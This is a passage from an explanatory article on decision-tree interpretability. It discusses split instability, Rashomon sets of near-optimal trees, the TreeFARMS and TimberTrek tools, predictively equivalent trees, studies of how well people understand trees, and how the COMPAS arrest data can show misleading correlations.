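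They also proved a result that helps explain this. Suppose someone removes k of n records, and the best score on the full data was S*. The tree that is best afterwards must already have had a score of at most (1 + ε)S* on the full data, where

ε = 2k / (n · S*)

If S* is 0.25 and we remove 1 percent of the records, ε is 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08. The tree that scores best after the removal was therefore already within 8 percent of the best score before it. A small change in the data can easily change the order of several good trees, though it can't make a bad tree the best one.

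More recent work also suggests that a tree's predictions can be stable when its tests are not, so steady accuracy is poor evidence that the paths are steady. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) compares ordinary trees with trees built to represent a random forest. When researchers retrained both kinds on different parts of the data, the ordinary trees varied substantially more in the variables they used for their splits, but the predictions were about equally stable. The representative trees used the same seven variables every time, including age, glucose and body mass index. In *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), researchers grew 20 trees for each of many datasets and looked for better training settings. The improved settings reduced the standard deviation of the prediction error by 22 percent but hardly affected how similar the trees' structures were.

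Larger datasets don't always help. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates the variation that comes from having few examples in a leaf from that due to the choice of splits. It proves that the second kind disappears with more data if the tree's structure stabilizes. The structure may never stabilize if two variables carry the same information, like weight and blood pressure in the earlier example of masking. Splits on either variable would then work equally well, however much data there was.

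The same work describes a practical check: regrowing the tree on many random resamples of the training data to see how much the prediction for a given input varies. One could also record the input's path through each tree. A variable that appears on the path in nearly every tree is much less likely to be there by accident.

### Thousands of equally good trees

Instead of resampling, researchers can look for all the trees that are nearly as good as the best one. Breiman called the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Xin and colleagues define the Rashomon set as all trees t with

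S(t) ≤ (1 + ε) · S*

where ε is now a tolerance that the user chooses. Suppose that λ is 0.01 and the best tree has 4 leaves and misclassifies 30 percent of the records, for a score of 0.34. With a tolerance of 5 percent, every tree with a score of up to 0.357 belongs to the set. A tree with 5 leaves and an error of 30.5 percent is included, because its score is 0.355.

Nobody can check all possible trees. Ten yes-or-no variables and at most four levels of tests already allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees. Xin and colleagues' program, TreeFARMS, builds trees piece by piece and adds the errors in the finished leaves to the penalty for all the leaves so far. If this sum is above the limit, every completed version of the tree will be too, so the program discards all trees that begin this way. Similar subtrees share storage, which keeps memory use manageable.

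The set of trees that score nearly as well as the best one can be enormous. The researchers used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, to predict who would be arrested within two years of release. After preparation, it has 6,907 records and 12 yes-or-no variables. With a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, about 10¹² trees scored within 15 percent of the best. Growing trees on random samples finds only a tiny part of such a set. On a small test problem, one sampling method found 488 different trees in 46 seconds, while TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ in the same time.

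With the whole set of good trees, one can check whether a variable matters in all of them or only in some, which a path through a single tree can't show. Xin and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest importance of each variable across the set. In data on coupons for bars, how often a person went to bars was the most important variable in all the good trees. In the COMPAS data, variables about earlier crimes were very important in some good trees, but not necessarily in all of them.

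*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) draws a whole set of trees at once as rings around a centre. The innermost ring shows the trees' first tests, the next ring shows the tests that follow, and so on outwards. The size of each segment reflects how many trees contain the sequence of tests from the centre to that segment. Clicking on a segment shows only the paths that begin with it, and selecting a segment at the end of a path opens an ordinary diagram of one tree.

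For COMPAS, Wang and colleagues drew 1,365 trees within 5 percent of the best score. More than half tested the number of earlier crimes first, and every tree used it somewhere. Only 33 trees used neither age nor sex. For a dataset about whether cars are acceptable to buyers, they drew 911 trees. About half first tested how many people the car can carry, and the other half its safety rating. Almost all of them used both variables in their first two levels of tests, so the variable a tree tests first is weak evidence of which of the two matters more.

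The models differ less than the number of trees suggests, because many of the trees give the same prediction for every possible input, not only for the inputs in the data. If the age threshold in the second patient tree were 45, it would apply the same tests as the first tree in reverse order and predict illness for the same people. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) reports a substantial number of such equivalent trees in the Rashomon sets for four datasets, including COMPAS.

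Equivalent trees can assign different importance to the same variable. A common measure of a variable's importance is the total impurity that its tests remove. In the tree for the ten patients that starts with blood pressure, the blood pressure test removes 0.333 and the age test removes 0.167. In the equivalent tree that starts with age, the age test removes 0.214 and the blood pressure test removes 0.286. Age therefore accounts for 33 percent of the total in the first tree and 43 percent in the second, although both trees make the same predictions. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* gives an example of two equivalent trees whose importance values differ greatly.

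Two trees can behave identically, so that a person who sees only their predictions can't tell which one is in use, yet their paths for the same patient may have no test in common. This makes it harder to treat the path as the reason for a prediction. Minimal sufficient explanations are the same for both trees, as long as the search for them isn't limited to variables on the path. For the 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120, both trees have the explanations "blood pressure 135 or lower" and "age 45 or younger", but each tree's path shows only one of them.

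Researchers have begun to remove the duplicates. One method reduces every tree to a shortest logical formula and compares the formulas. Marques-Silva (2025), in *Efficient &amp; Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, shows that this can take exponentially long and can give a wrong answer if two conditions aren't met. A more direct test checks every pair of paths, one from each tree, that a single input could follow. The trees are equivalent if the paths in each pair end in the same prediction. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) proposes keeping one tree, in its simplest form, from each group of equivalent trees.

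Considering what a tree predicts, rather than how it is drawn, also helps when information is missing. If nobody has measured a 40-year-old's blood pressure, the tree that starts with blood pressure can't run its first test. But it would predict "healthy" for any blood pressure, so the missing value doesn't matter.

### Can people use the path?

Izza and colleagues argue for short explanations partly by citing George Miller's 1956 "magical number seven" paper on how much information people can process at once. Experiments with trees are better evidence than Miller's paper, which supports their case only indirectly because a person reading a tree doesn't have to remember the path.

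In the animal-classification study by Piltaver and colleagues, people took longer to reach deeper leaves, so removing unnecessary tests would probably save time. But people made more mistakes when working out what would change an animal's class than when following a path. To find out what a prediction depends on, a reader has to check the other paths too, as the example of the 40-year-old with low blood pressure shows.

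Trees may not be the best format for such questions either. For *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues gave people problems to solve using models in different formats. People answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and their outcomes in a grid. Larger models led to slower and less accurate answers.

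These experiments measured whether people could read a model. They didn't test whether people understand a prediction better from a minimal explanation than from the full path, so the benefit of removing redundant tests is plausible but unproven. The evidence for drawings of whole Rashomon sets is even weaker. Wang and colleagues illustrate TimberTrek with two invented users, a data scientist and a developer at an insurance company. These examples show what the tool can do, but not whether real users would draw the right conclusions from it.

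### When a correct path shows a misleading correlation

Even a short path that appears in every good tree describes only the model and the data behind it. For the COMPAS trees, for example, Wang and colleagues describe the prediction as whether a person will reoffend, but according to Xin and colleagues, the data record whether the person was arrested. Police don't discover every crime, and they make more arrests where they patrol more. Someone in a heavily patrolled area may therefore have a longer record and a higher chance of another arrest than someone elsewhere who behaves the same way. A path from "more than three earlier crimes" to "will reoffend" would then describe the model accurately, but the correlation it shows would come partly from policing.

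Choosing among many good trees adds another risk. Xin and colleagues suggest that users might pick a tree that agrees with possible causal hypotheses. This is sensible if other evidence supports the hypothesis, since the tree will probably be more useful when conditions change. But a tree chosen this way provides no new evidence for the hypothesis. In a set of 10¹² trees, people with incompatible theories could each find one that seems to confirm their own.

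Choosing one of the 33 trees without age or sex has a similar limitation. None of its paths contain a test on age, but older people have had more time to build up a criminal record, so the number of earlier crimes still gives some information about age. The path shows that the model doesn't use age directly, but not that age has no influence on the prediction.

A readable path makes some false correlations easier to catch. If someone trained a tree to tell wolves from huskies using named properties of photographs, a path from "snow in the background" to "wolf" would reveal the shortcut, because readers know that the background doesn't determine the species. In medicine, readers often lack such knowledge. The ten-patient tree, for example, can't show whether high blood pressure causes the illness. To find out, researchers have to lower blood pressure in patients, ideally in a randomized trial,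 and see whether fewer of them become ill.
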